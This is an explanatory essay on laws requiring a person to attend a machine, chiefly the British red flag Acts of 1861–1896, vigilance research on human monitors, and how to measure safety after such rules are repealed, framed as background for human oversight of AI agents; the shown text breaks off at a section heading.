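# When machines outgrew rules requiring human attendance: red flag laws, later cases and AI agents

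## What attendance rules ask of people, and how to judge their removal

Governments have often allowed a new machine into public use only if a person stayed with it. The famous example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a steam engine on the road with a red flag. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also require a person to oversee the system. Such a condition can become impractical when the machine gets too fast to walk in front of, when there are too many machines for the people available, or when the attendant's wages exceed what the machine saves. What happens to safety then depends largely on what the person was there to do and whether a person could actually do it.

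### Terms, and the jobs behind them

An attendance rule is a legal requirement that a person be with a machine, or watch it, while it works. The 1865 requirement for a walker is an example. An approval rule requires a person to agree to a machine's action or decision before it takes effect, as when a regulator requires a loan officer to sign each refusal that a scoring program recommends. A person can attend a machine without approving what it does, or approve without attending. A guard who rides on a train attends it but approves nothing, and the loan officer can approve in the morning what the program recommended overnight.

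Engineers also distinguish between having a human "in the loop" and having one "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop cannot complete an action until a person has acted. For example, a payment program may fill in a transfer but not send it until a clerk presses a button. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An automatic boiler control works this way, and it keeps running the boiler if the operator does nothing.

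An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as code, web browsers or payment accounts to carry out tasks with many steps. For example, an agent told to arrange a business trip might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay for the tickets.

A person whom the law requires to attend a machine may have any of five jobs. The simplest is warning other people that the machine is coming, which a bell or a lamp may do as well. The second is stopping the machine, which requires a control within reach and time to use it. An interlock, a device that makes a dangerous action impossible until a safety condition is met, can do this without anyone's attention. The third is noticing faults, which is more open-ended because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. A worker may smell hot oil, for example, when the machine has no sensor to detect it. The fourth is running the machine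 by hand after the automatic control has failed, which requires skill as well as presence. The fifth is taking the blame. If the law names an attendant, there is a person to question, discipline or sue after an accident, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

A replacement can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose a factory replaces the worker who stood by a stamping press with a gate that cuts the power whenever it is open. The gate protects fingers better than the worker did, but it can't detect a cracked bearing that the worker would have heard. And if the press hurts somebody, the factory, the press maker and the gate maker can each blame the others. An inspector who counted only finger injuries would judge the change a success and miss both problems.

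In *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), the technology law scholar Meg Jones examined five legal responses to automation, including rules on railroad safety and robocalls. Jones argued that simply adding a person to the loop, or removing one, had left the values lawmakers meant to protect more exposed than before. Jones attributed this to lawmakers focusing on what the machine could do and neglecting how much the person and the machine depended on each other. Five cases cannot establish how common the pattern is, but they suggest that lawmakers need to consider more than whether to keep or remove the person.

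### Watching a machine that rarely fails

To notice faults or take over, a person must be paying attention. Systematic research on how long people can do so began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the commission to 1943.

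Mackworth published the first results in 1948. Subjects watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key to report it. *Vigilance*, by the human factors researcher Judi See (2014), gives the ordinary step as 0.3 inch and the double step as 0.6 inch. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the double step came 12 times in 20 minutes, or one step in every hundred.

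*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies volume *Workload Transition*, reports that detection accuracy in the two-hour sessions fell by about 10 percent after only 30 minutes. It then declined more gradually. Other subjects worked two half-hours with a half-hour break between them, and their performance recovered fully. Mackworth also tried raising the stakes. Shalev says some subjects had a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour, with a warning to expect more signals there, but this made no difference. Others waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. They did worse overall, presumably because they were listening for the phone, but improved sharply when the call came. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, class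 both the call and the rest break as interruptions. They report that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A fall of 10 percent is modest, and later work leaves room for argument about how large the problem is. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that with stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, gave larger losses, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. Teichner also sharply criticized the data, since most experimenters gave their subjects little practice and seldom established how well they could detect the signal when fresh. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, subjects showed little or no decline over several hours, though they missed many signals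 throughout. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking.

For someone attending a safe machine, the rarity of faults may matter more than the length of the shift. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which subjects trained on rare signals kept doing worse even after signals became frequent. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports a more extreme result. Participants watched for targets in 110-second blocks that contained either 16 targets or two. With frequent targets they improved over the first five blocks, until they missed about 17 percent, while with rare targets they got worse and missed 76 percent by the last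 block. A single block with two targets is weak evidence, but the gap was present from the fourth block onwards. An attendant whose machine goes wrong once a year gets far less practice than participants in either condition, so each improvement in the machine makes the attendant's job harder to do well.

The best-known account of where this leads is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the rest, and take over when it fails.

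Taking over is difficult. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Knowledge of the process fades too. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but somebody responding to an alarm has no time to do that. And because the alarm sounds when something is already wrong, the job requires more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has faded.

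Bainbridge also pointed out that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had once run plants by hand and still relied on those skills, which later generations would not have. A good safety record in the first years after a repeal may therefore be partly due to training that operators no longer receive.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but someone must still notice if it fails. The classic way to keep operators attentive is to have them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The more serious problem is logical, because the owner installs automatic control to do the job better than the operator and then tells the operator to check it. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", since if a computer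 takes more factors into account, and does so faster, a person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

The half-hour limit is stronger than Mackworth's figures warrant, since his subjects kept catching signals for two hours, though fewer of them. The argument about skill and checking does not depend on it. Bainbridge did not conclude that the operator should be removed. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure would unfold in seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge held that nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, Bainbridge recommended practice, either on a simulator or through a short period of manual control each shift, and suspected that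 the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. A rule that requires only a person's presence provides for none of this. It does ensure that someone can be blamed, in a job Bainbridge described as "very boring but very responsible".

### Counting the harm after a repeal

After a legislature drops an attendance rule, deaths may rise even if the machine has become safer, because repeal tends to make the machine cheaper to run and people then use it more. Judging whether it became safer therefore requires a death rate as well as a count. The rate is the number of deaths divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity over which they are counted, such as miles driven or crossings in use.

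In an invented town of 100,000 people, each motor wagon carries one rider. In the last year of the attendance rule, the wagons cover a million miles and kill ten people, five riders and five people on foot. Twenty years later, with the population unchanged, the wagons cover twenty million miles and kill forty people, twenty riders and twenty people on foot.

| Measure | Last year of the rule | Twenty years later | Change |
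|---|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled | 1 million | 20 million | 20 times as many |
| Deaths | 10 | 40 | 4 times as many |
| Deaths per million miles | 10 | 2 | One fifth |
| Deaths on foot per 100,000 residents | 5 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| Rider deaths per million miles | 5 | 1 | One fifth |

For a resident who never rides, the fourfold rise is the figure that matters. Their yearly chance of being killed by a wagon has gone from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, even though each mile is safer. A rider faces a fifth of the old risk on a given journey. If cheaper wagons lead that rider to travel twenty times as far, their yearly risk also rises fourfold, but they get the extra journeys in return, while the resident gets perhaps cheaper deliveries.

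Measuring the effect of the repeal would require knowing what would have happened in the same town with the rule still in force, which neither figure shows. Much else changes in twenty years. New users arrive, and beginners may crash more often than experienced users, which can raise the rate for a while even if the machine is no worse. Better medicine reduces deaths without preventing collisions, so injuries and collisions are worth counting too where records exist. Better rods do prevent collisions, and might have done so even if an attendant had still been required. What people would have used instead also matters, since horses kill people too. It helps to compare the town with a neighbouring one that kept its rule, or with its own trend before repeal, but historical records are often too sparse for either.

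A short record without deaths is weak evidence that a new arrangement is safer than the old one. If one person died per million miles under the old arrangement, the new one would have to run for about three million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95 percent confidence that it was safer. At the old rate, we would expect three deaths over that distance, but about one time in twenty there would be none by chance (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

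The choice of cases can mislead as badly as the choice of denominator. People tend to remember the repeals that make the old rule look silly, and a history built only from those would count against attendance rules in general. The six cases here are the red flag law, the riders who led freight trains through Manhattan, the keepers of level crossings, airliner crews, stock trading and driverless cars. They include rules that governments dropped, rules that they partly restored after something went wrong, and at least one that they have kept, the requirement for a second pilot in an airliner. The sample is small and drawn mostly from Britain and the United States. The rules that survived are the most useful check on the rest, because in those cases somebody looked for a replacement for the required person and did not find one good enough.

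## The British red flag law and its repeal, 1861 to 1896

A series of Acts of Parliament governed steam engines on British roads from 1861. Only one of them required a red flag, and that requirement lasted from 1865 to 1878. Light vehicles still had to have a person walking in front until 1896, and heavy engines had to have someone to help with horses for about thirty years after that.

| Act | Vehicles | People required | Person on foot | Speed limit, country and town |
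|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | All road locomotives | Two | None | 10 and 5 mph |
| 1865 | All road locomotives | Three | 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | 4 and 2 mph |
| 1878 | All road locomotives | Three | 20 yards ahead, no flag | 4 and 2 mph |
| 1896 | Those under three tons | No set number | None | 14 mph |
| 1898 | Heavier ones | Three, or two for a steamroller | Accompanies the engine, at no set distance | 4 and 2 mph |

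The table leaves out the extra attendants that the Acts required for trains of waggons.

### Why engine users wanted the 1865 Act

By 1860 nearly all the steam vehicles on the roads were traction engines, heavy machines that could propel themselves, pull waggons and power farm equipment. A contractor with a steam plough would take the engine from farm to farm, stand it at the edge of a field and haul the plough across on a wire rope. The law let horses tow such an engine along the road, but its makers and users wanted a settled right to drive it under its own power.

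The *Locomotive Act 1861* set fairly lenient rules for engines on the road. It required at least two people to drive or conduct an engine, and a third to take charge of the waggons if it pulled more than two. The engine could travel at up to 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns, and nobody had to walk in front.

Engine owners' difficulty came from another section, which let the Home Secretary restrict engines in any district where people complained of danger or nuisance. John Agnew, who has traced the Act's history through newspapers of the time, reports that these "Banning Orders" hampered farm work more and more from 1862. Where one was in force, a ploughing engine could not travel by road in daytime, even from one field to another. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons in 1865 that he had never forbidden the engines altogether. His orders, he said, generally confined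 them to the hours between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning, according to Hansard, the published record of debates in Parliament. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords that it was very hard to get an engine into a field in the dark, and that he would have to give his up if anyone enforced such hours against him.

The bill that became the red flag law was meant to end these Banning Orders. The Earl of Hardwicke, who moved it in the Lords, said in Hansard that appeals to the Home Secretary had almost entirely put a stop to a valuable means of haulage. The 1865 Act repealed the section of the *Locomotive Act 1861* that contained the power to make them. In exchange, engine owners accepted lower speeds, a third crew member and the walker. For a farmer in a district with a Banning Order, the Act was therefore partly a relaxation,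 since the engine could move by day again. The gain was smaller in towns, where the Act let local authorities set their own hours. Agnew lists five places, including London and Cambridge, that imposed new orders before the end of 1865. One order allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning.

### The walker's duties and the arguments over them

The new Act allowed engines up to nine feet wide and fourteen tons in weight. Mr Fellowes, an MP, pointed out that many lanes were only twelve or fourteen feet wide, so any vehicle meeting an engine there would be stuck. He wanted to keep engines off roads narrower than twenty feet. The Commons refused after a member objected that this would shut engines out of Devon and Somerset. Grey called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and said there had been fatal accidents, though he gave no number.

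Most of the debate was about how often an engine would frighten a horse, which could then bolt, overturn a carriage and kill the people in it. Mr Henley thought that well-bred horses had the courage to pass an engine and that low-bred ones would shy. Colonel Sykes said that horses were more likely to take fright at the heaps of stones beside the road. Mr Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham stating that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. In the Lords, the Earl of Caithness said he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse. He blamed carters, who would seize a horse's head and shake it when they saw an engine coming. All of this evidence was anecdotal, and much of it came from people who owned engines or wanted to help those who did. Nobody produced a count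 of accidents or of engines, so Parliament could not tell whether the danger was large.

Mr Ayrton, the member for Tower Hamlets, objected to the low speed limits because a slow engine occupies the road for longer and holds up more of the traffic behind it. He argued that 10 mph might be better than two in London. His argument is sound on obstruction but does not address the horses, which would have had less time to get used to a faster engine. The final Act kept the lower limits.

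The members spent longer on how far ahead the walker should be. Fellowes wanted a hundred yards. Mr John Hardy agreed, because a carriage driving fast down a lane might otherwise reach the engine before anyone could prevent an accident. Sir William Miles replied that at a hundred yards the driver would often not see the walker. Sir John Shelley said that the walker might as well be in the next parish, and Mr Bentinck wanted him just in front. Sir Edward Dering thought that the distance should be long on a straight road and shorter in a town or a winding lane, and doubted that a committee could fix it. Sir Baldwin Leighton defended a compulsory distance, saying that without one the attendant would usually be chatting with the man on the engine. The Commons voted by 90 to 32 to change "not less than" sixty yards to "not more than", and then by 73 to 35 to keep sixty rather than a hundred.

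In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that a man who under the bill need be no more than sixty yards ahead could be five yards ahead, where he would be no use. Carnarvon also described the man as signalling with his hand. The Act as passed requires a red flag, its most famous feature, and a minimum of sixty yards, so both must have been added after that debate, most likely in the select committee to which the Lords sent the bill.

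The statute required the walker to stay at least sixty yards ahead of the engine on foot, carry the red flag "constantly displayed", warn people riding or driving horses, signal the engine driver to stop when necessary, and help horses and carriages past. The driver could not sound the whistle or let off steam on the road. An engine covers sixty yards in about half a minute at 4 mph and about a minute at 2 mph, so a rider had that long to dismount or turn into a gateway.

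Most of this was work that a person could do well. The walker warned people, passed on the order to stop and held nervous horses. He did not have to watch the engine for faults, which he could hardly have noticed from that distance, and he could not drive it. On a road full of horses he would have had something to do every few minutes, so the job was not much like watching Mackworth's clock. But he could do it only at walking pace, so the walker and the 4 mph limit depended on each other. A faster engine would have made his job impossible even if Parliament had still required a walker.

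Some members thought the public's real safeguard was the owner's liability for accidents rather than the walker. Mr Warner made this argument and added that makers could design the noise out of the engines. Grey secured a clause preserving the right to sue for damages. Mr Hunt then asked who would pay the penalties if an owner sent out the proper number of attendants and one of them neglected his duty, and Henley complained that he could not tell from the bill who would be responsible. Parliament addressed Hunt's question in 1898, when it allowed an owner charged with an offence to escape the fine by proving that he had taken due care and that an employee had committed the offence without his knowledge. The court would convict the employee instead.

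### The end of the flag in 1878

A flagman could easily neglect to display the flag. Herts Past Policing's *Waving (or not) of a red flag* reproduces evidence from the prosecution of an engine crew in Hertfordshire. A constable testified that the flagman had kept his hands in his pockets the whole time, and other witnesses said he never unfurled the flag. The stoker agreed that the man's hands were in his pockets but said the flag hung over his arm, with perhaps two folds showing.

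By 1877 the flag had critics in Parliament. Colonel Chaplin, introducing a bill to revise the Acts, called it a useless precaution and said that witnesses before a select committee had shown that it frightened horses considerably. That evidence came largely from interested parties. According to Hansard, another member noted in the same debate that twelve of the fifteen witnesses before the 1873 committee made engines or otherwise promoted them. Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters, which a third member dismissed as "mere playing". He said that the flag had often dwindled to "a coloured rag on a little stick", but argued that if there was to be a man in front, people had to be able to pick him out in a crowd.

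The Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 removed the flag requirement in England and Wales. The attendant now had to walk at least twenty yards ahead of the engine and help horses and carriages past if they needed it. The Act also removed the express duties to warn riders and signal the driver, although the attendant presumably went on doing both. It kept the speed limits and the crew of three.

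Many accounts nevertheless date the end of the flag requirement to 1896. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, says the Act of that year repealed it. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects this mistake and attributes it partly to the London to Brighton car run, which motorists first held on 14 November 1896 to mark the new Act. People later thought the run celebrated the end of the flag requirement.

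The mistake has some basis in fact, because some county authorities passed byelaws that kept the flag, though they had no power to do so. West Sussex required one man with a flag in front and another behind. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) reports that when Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz cars, was told to have a flag carried, no size was stated. He had his young son carry a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it, which infuriated the police.

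### The steam tricycle and the first cars

The 1865 Act applied to every locomotive moved "by Steam or any other than Animal Power". It set a maximum weight but no minimum. This hardly mattered until 1881, because almost everything the Act covered was a traction engine. That year, Sir Thomas Parkyns rode on the road on a pedal tricycle with a small steam engine attached.

Motorcycle Timeline's *1880-1889*, an enthusiast's chronicle, reports that the tricycle had drawn orders at the Stanley Show, an exhibition of cycles. Magistrates then fined Parkyns a shilling. He appealed in *Parkyns v Priest*, arguing that such light tricycles had not existed when Parliament passed the law. He lost, which meant that a machine for one rider needed three attendants, one of them on foot. The decision is easy to understand given the law's wording, because to exempt the tricycle the court would have had to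 invent a weight or speed below which a vehicle no longer counted as a locomotive.

No official could make an exception. When a member of the Commons asked for new regulations after a traction engine accident in 1883, Sir Charles Dilke, the minister responsible, replied that the Acts did not authorise his department to issue any (Hansard). Counties could add byelaws, but only another Act could change the rules themselves.

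The same rules applied to petrol cars. In October 1895 police in Farnham stopped John Henry Knight's small car, which weighed under five hundredweight, and magistrates fined Knight and his driver half a crown each. In January 1896 a constable at Paddock Wood in Kent saw Walter Arnold's imported Benz pass his cottage at about 8 mph and caught up with it half an hour later. Historic UK's *Walter Arnold and the World's First Ever Speeding Ticket* lists the charges: using a locomotive without a horse, having fewer than three people in charge of it, exceeding 2 mph, and not displaying a name and address. Arnold's barrister argued, as Parkyns had, that Parliament had not foreseen such a vehicle when it passed the Acts. Arnold paid 8 shillings in fines and nearly £4 in costs.

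Enforcement was patchy. Arnold's barrister also named two prominent motorists, Sir David Salomons and Evelyn Ellis, who had driven without any trouble. Ellis took a car from Southampton to Malvern in July 1895 and, by one account, tried to get himself prosecuted but failed. The law was still an obstacle to selling cars, because buyers could not know whether the police would enforce it against them.

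### The exemption of 1896

On 23 April 1896 Lord Harris moved a bill in the Lords to exempt light vehicles from the Acts. He spoke for the Local Government Board, which was responsible for the bill and had inherited it from the previous government. According to Hansard, he said the courts had extended the word "locomotive" to anything not moved by a man's legs or drawn by a horse. Even a motor tricycle, he said, needed three men, one of them walking forty yards ahead with a flag. Neither the distance nor the flag matched the general law of 1896, which required the man to walk only twenty yards ahead and did not require a flag. Since the bill's own sponsor got these details wrong, it is not surprising that later writers did too.

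Harris admitted that the Board had drafted the bill "in the dark" because Britain had no experience of light locomotives. For example, the Board first proposed a weight limit of two tons, which would cover most of the vehicles in use on the Continent but would, he had heard, exclude electric omnibuses entirely. He said that a horse omnibus weighed 1¾ tons and suggested that it would be fair to add 1½ tons for the pair of horses, since a motor vehicle carried its motor with it. Parliament eventually settled on three tons.

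The rule had helped to keep the Board ignorant, because nobody could find out how a motor vehicle behaved in British traffic without a man walking ahead of it while the law required one. The Board looked abroad for evidence, but to learn more it had to relax the rule first. Harris made much the same point, saying he hoped the bill would let manufacturers experiment and gradually produce the experience that the Board lacked.

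The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* (text on the legal database vLex) exempted vehicles under three tons unladen from the older Acts. To qualify, a vehicle could draw no more than one other vehicle, the two together could weigh no more than four tons, and it could give off no smoke or visible vapour except in limited circumstances. Exempt vehicles had their own rules, including a bell and a speed limit, but did not need a person walking ahead or a minimum crew.

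### Heavy engines after 1896

The old law still applied to everything above the weight limit, though the Locomotives Act 1898 revised it. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a series that a barrister wrote for the motor trade in 1916, sets out the rules for heavy engines at that time. Two people had to drive or attend to the engine. Unless it was a steamroller, a third had to accompany it and help anyone in charge of a horse, but no longer had to walk in front. Somebody had to stay with the engine if it stood on a highway with its fire alight. The speed limits were still 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns.

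The authorities did enforce these rules. According to vLex's report of *Cooper v Hawkins*, prosecutors charged a man with driving a steam engine through Aldershot at more than 3 mph in February 1903. He escaped liability only because the engine belonged to the Crown, which the Act did not mention.

Officials narrowed the class of heavy engines. An order of 1904 changed the weight limit for the exempt vehicles, and by 1916, according to an earlier article in the Commercial Motor series, a locomotive was roughly a vehicle that weighed more than five tons or drew more than one trailer. New machines could still be classed as heavy. In 1928 Commercial Motor reported a prosecution in Manchester over a Scammell lorry that could carry a very heavy load at 8 to 10 mph. If it counted as a heavy locomotive, it needed a third man and could go no faster than 2 mph. The owner's representative argued that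 vehicles of this kind would then need their own legislation. Parkyns had faced much the same difficulty with his tricycle 47 years earlier.

The old scheme most probably ended with the *Road Traffic Act 1930*, which sorted motor vehicles into new classes by weight and use. The Act defined heavy locomotives as those over eleven and a half tons, and light locomotives as those between seven and a quarter and eleven and a half. It also repealed several sections of the *Locomotive Act 1861* and the 1896 exemption, which no longer had any rules to exempt vehicles from. If the scheme did end then, the 4 and 2 mph limits lasted about 65 years, and for more than half of that time they applied only to the kind of machine Parliament had in mind in 1865.

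The 1896 repeal therefore applied to only one class of machine. Parliament let light road vehicles travel without an attendant but kept the requirement for heavy engines, which frightened horses most and were slow enough for a person to keep up with.

### Vermont and Pennsylvania

At least one American state copied the idea. An 1894 Vermont law required anyone in charge of a steam-propelled vehicle, other than a road roller, to send a person "of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile ahead to warn people with livestock. At night, that person had to carry a red light. The distance, 220 yards, was nearly four times the one Britain set in 1865, and on most roads it was too far for the driver and the person ahead to signal to each other. Vermont repealed the law after two years.

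In the usual version of a better-known story, Pennsylvania's legislature passed a bill in 1896 requiring a motorist who met livestock to stop, take the car apart and hide the pieces in the bushes until the animals calmed down, but the governor vetoed it. The story is usually told without a bill number or the text of the veto. The date is also suspect, because the legislature then held its regular sessions in odd-numbered years. The story is probably folklore, so it is not good evidence of how American states regulated cars.

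### Did railway and horse interests write the law?

The Independent (2015) states that the 1865 Act followed "intense lobbying" by the operators of horse-drawn carriages and by the railways. *Boiler Wrecks* repeats the claim, citing that article. Both trades had a motive, since an engine that could haul goods cheaply by road might take business from either. Caithness estimated that engines cost a tenth as much as horses.

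The debates of 1865 suggest that the bill was meant to make engines easier to use, which counts against the idea that carriage operators and railways wrote it. Hardwicke presented it as a remedy for the Banning Orders, Kinnaird supported it as an engine owner, and its full title referred to using locomotives "for agricultural and other Purposes". Agnew likewise attributes the change in the law to campaigning against the orders. Peers who worried about horses attacked the bill as too lax. Carnarvon said that it removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the 1861 Act, and Viscount Melville had considered moving to reject it.

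This does not rule out influence behind the scenes. The flag and the sixty-yard minimum seem to have come from the Lords' committee, and Hansard records Kinnaird's complaint that the committee's members seemed chosen to defeat the bill indirectly. But he did not accuse the railways, and landowners who kept carriages and hunting horses had their own reasons to want engines under control.

The claim may also have originated in an earlier period. Steam coaches carried passengers in the 1820s and 1830s, and some people opposed them quite openly. One member told the Commons in 1877 about a steam carriage that ran near Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. He said the road's trustees first raised the tolls and then covered the road with broken stone, which shattered the wheels every day until the boiler burst and killed the passengers. In 1906 Knight blamed turnpike trustees, coach owners and railway companies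 for destroying the steam coach about seventy years earlier, which would put the lobbying some thirty years before the red flag law.

### Did the law cost Britain its lead in cars?

The evidence that the law held back motor vehicles in Britain comes mainly from light vehicles. The law required three attendants even for a two-seater, which very likely reduced sales. The Parkyns tricycle had customers until the court ruled against it. According to Motorcycle Timeline, another British maker, J. D. Roots, sent all his motor tricycles to France to avoid the law. Harris, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate, told the Lords that it was plainly impossible to make and use light locomotives under the existing conditions, and that people in Britain faced obstacles that did not exist elsewhere.

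The larger claim, that Britain had a lead and lost it, is much weaker. Britain had led in steam coaches. According to Agnew's notes, Walter Hancock's carriage made 158 trips in London and carried 2,980 passengers in about a month of 1836. But that business was gone long before the first Locomotive Act. The petrol car came from Germany, where Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler both had vehicles running in 1885. An Englishman, Edward Butler, had shown plans for a petrol tricycle the year before but had not yet built it.

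Heavy engines continued to improve and spread under the Act, although a writer quoted in the Independent article maintains that it all but ended innovation in powered road transport in Britain for more than 25 years. Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that the construction of the engines' wheels had improved immensely since 1861, and that every manufacturer agreed that the use of engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. Manufacturers had an interest in making their trade sound important, but another member complained that near Hull the engines were already driving private carriages off the roads. Owners of traction engines could tolerate the requirement for a man in front because the engines were slow anyway, and an owner who saved most of the cost of a team of horses could afford the man's wages.

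*Boiler Wrecks* warns modern lawmakers with the claim that the law lost Britain its lead, but states in a footnote that proving this is beyond its scope and that its argument requires only that people have believed it. Proof would require an estimate of how many cars British firms would have made without the law, and comparison with France and Germany can't provide one because they differed from Britain in too many other ways. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the Acts held back light motor vehicles in Britain from 1881 at the earliest until 1896.

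It is harder to say how much of that delay the walker caused, because few people would have bought a car that could not legally exceed 4 mph, even without somebody walking in front. In 1907 a writer in Commercial Motor considered whether the Renard road train, a new type of vehicle with several powered trucks, could run in Britain under the traction engine rules. He thought the speed limit alone would make it useless.

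## What replaced the walking attendant, and what happened to road deaths

When Parliament let light vehicles travel without a walker in 1896, it required equipment on the vehicle and gave the driver new duties. Ordinary drivers did not have to pass a test until 1935. Road deaths were rising when national records began in 1926 and reached their peacetime peak in 1966, although the risk per mile was falling by then.

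### The bell, the lamp and the speed limit

*The Motor Laws as They Exist*, a chapter in a 1902 handbook for motorists, reprints the 1896 Act and the order the Local Government Board made under it that November. Together, the Act and the order covered most of what the walking attendant had done.

| What the walker did | What the 1896 rules required |
|---|---|
| Warned people with horses | A bell or similar device, which the driver had to sound whenever necessary, and after dark a white light in front and a red one behind |
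| Signalled the driver to stop | The driver had to stop if a constable, or anyone with a restive horse, asked or raised a hand |
| Kept the machine to walking pace | A limit of 12 mph, or less for heavier vehicles, and two independent brakes |
| Helped horses past | Nothing, except that the driver had to stay stopped for as long as was reasonably necessary |

The 1865 Act had banned drivers from sounding the whistle, but light vehicles raised the worry that they would be too quiet. According to Hansard, the member who moved the clause on lamps told the Commons on 30 July 1896 that cars would be "comparatively noiseless", and that public safety therefore depended on people seeing them after dark. The law had required lamps on bicycles since 1888. The government agreed that cars needed lamps but wanted the Board to make the rule. Sir Henry Fowler objected that the Board was already undermanned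 and overworked, and other members wanted the requirement in the statute. Parliament put the lamp requirement in the Act and left the details to the Board.

A rider had less time to react, because a car at 12 mph covers sixty yards in about ten seconds, a third of the time an engine took at 4 mph. The rules partly made up for this by making the car easier to stop. Each of its two brakes had to be strong enough to lock a pair of wheels, and a rider could now signal the driver directly instead of through a flagman. But no attendant was there to hold the horse's head if it panicked.

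The order also required the person in charge to be "competent to control" the vehicle, but it did not define competence or provide any way to check it.

Members spent much of that day's debate on speed. Mr Luttrell proposed a limit of 14 mph because he doubted that the police could apply the existing offence of furious driving to cars. According to Hansard, he said policemen judged furious driving largely by how hard the horse was working. A fast horse could do ten or twelve miles an hour without getting its driver into trouble, while a slow horse whipped up to ten would seem to be driven furiously. A car ran as smoothly at one speed as at another, so a constable would have no such sign. The police could enforce a limit in miles per hour by timing a car over a measured distance, though the limit took no account of how crowded the road was.

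Several members wanted a limit of 10 mph, as did the Central Chamber of Agriculture, which represented farmers. Mr Banbury reminded the House that country roads had sharp corners. Sir James Fergusson said that coaches used to go faster than 10 mph, and that a car could stop more easily than a heavy coach with four horses and no brake. Captain Bethell opposed any fixed figure because the machines would improve and get lighter. Mr Flavin, an Irish member, suggested a limit halfway between 10 and 14 mph.

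Parliament kept a ceiling of 14 mph but let the Board set a lower limit. The Board chose 12 mph, which was also Flavin's figure. The limit was 8 mph for vehicles of one and a half to two tons, 5 mph for heavier ones, and 6 mph for any vehicle towing another. The order fixed these limits for six months, and after that until the Board decided otherwise.

The Board could now change the rules for light vehicles on brakes, lamps and speeds below the ceiling without a new Act of Parliament. It had not had this kind of power over traction engines, as Dilke told the Commons in 1883. Henry Chaplin, the Board's president (not the Colonel Chaplin who attacked the flag in 1877), argued for this flexibility because cars were a new subject and more experience would help. He also said the right speed for the Strand, a crowded London street, would not suit country roads.

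### The death of Bridget Driscoll

Bridget Driscoll, who died on 17 August 1896, was the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a petrol car. A new Act raising the speed limit and abolishing the flagman had passed three days earlier, but it did not come into force until 14 November, so the repeal did not cause her death. BBC News' *How the UK's first fatal car accident unfolded* (2010) wrongly places her death a few weeks after these changes. The accident happened off the public road, in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in south-east London, where the car was giving demonstration rides.

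Driscoll, a labourer's wife aged 44, had gone there for a fête with her daughter May. The driver, Arthur Edsall, told the inquest that he had been doing 4 mph and had rung his bell and shouted. A domestic servant said the car was going as fast as a good horse could gallop. That seems unlikely, since the inquest also heard that the car's top speed was 8 mph and that someone had deliberately limited it further. Driscoll hesitated in front of the car and seemed bewildered. Her daughter said Edsall had zigzagged towards them and did not seem to understand what he was doing. He had been driving for three weeks, and nobody had told him which side of the road to keep to. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death.

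If Edsall told the truth, a car killed a pedestrian at the old country speed limit after its driver gave the kind of warning the new Act required. One disputed case is poor evidence of how well bells worked in general, but it suggests that a bell might fail because a pedestrian has to know what is coming and which way to move. According to BBC News, Britain had fewer than 20 petrol cars at the time, and Driscoll may never have seen one moving. The case also shows how little training a driver could have had, and the 1896 rules did almost nothing to change that.

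### Number plates, licences, insurance and tests

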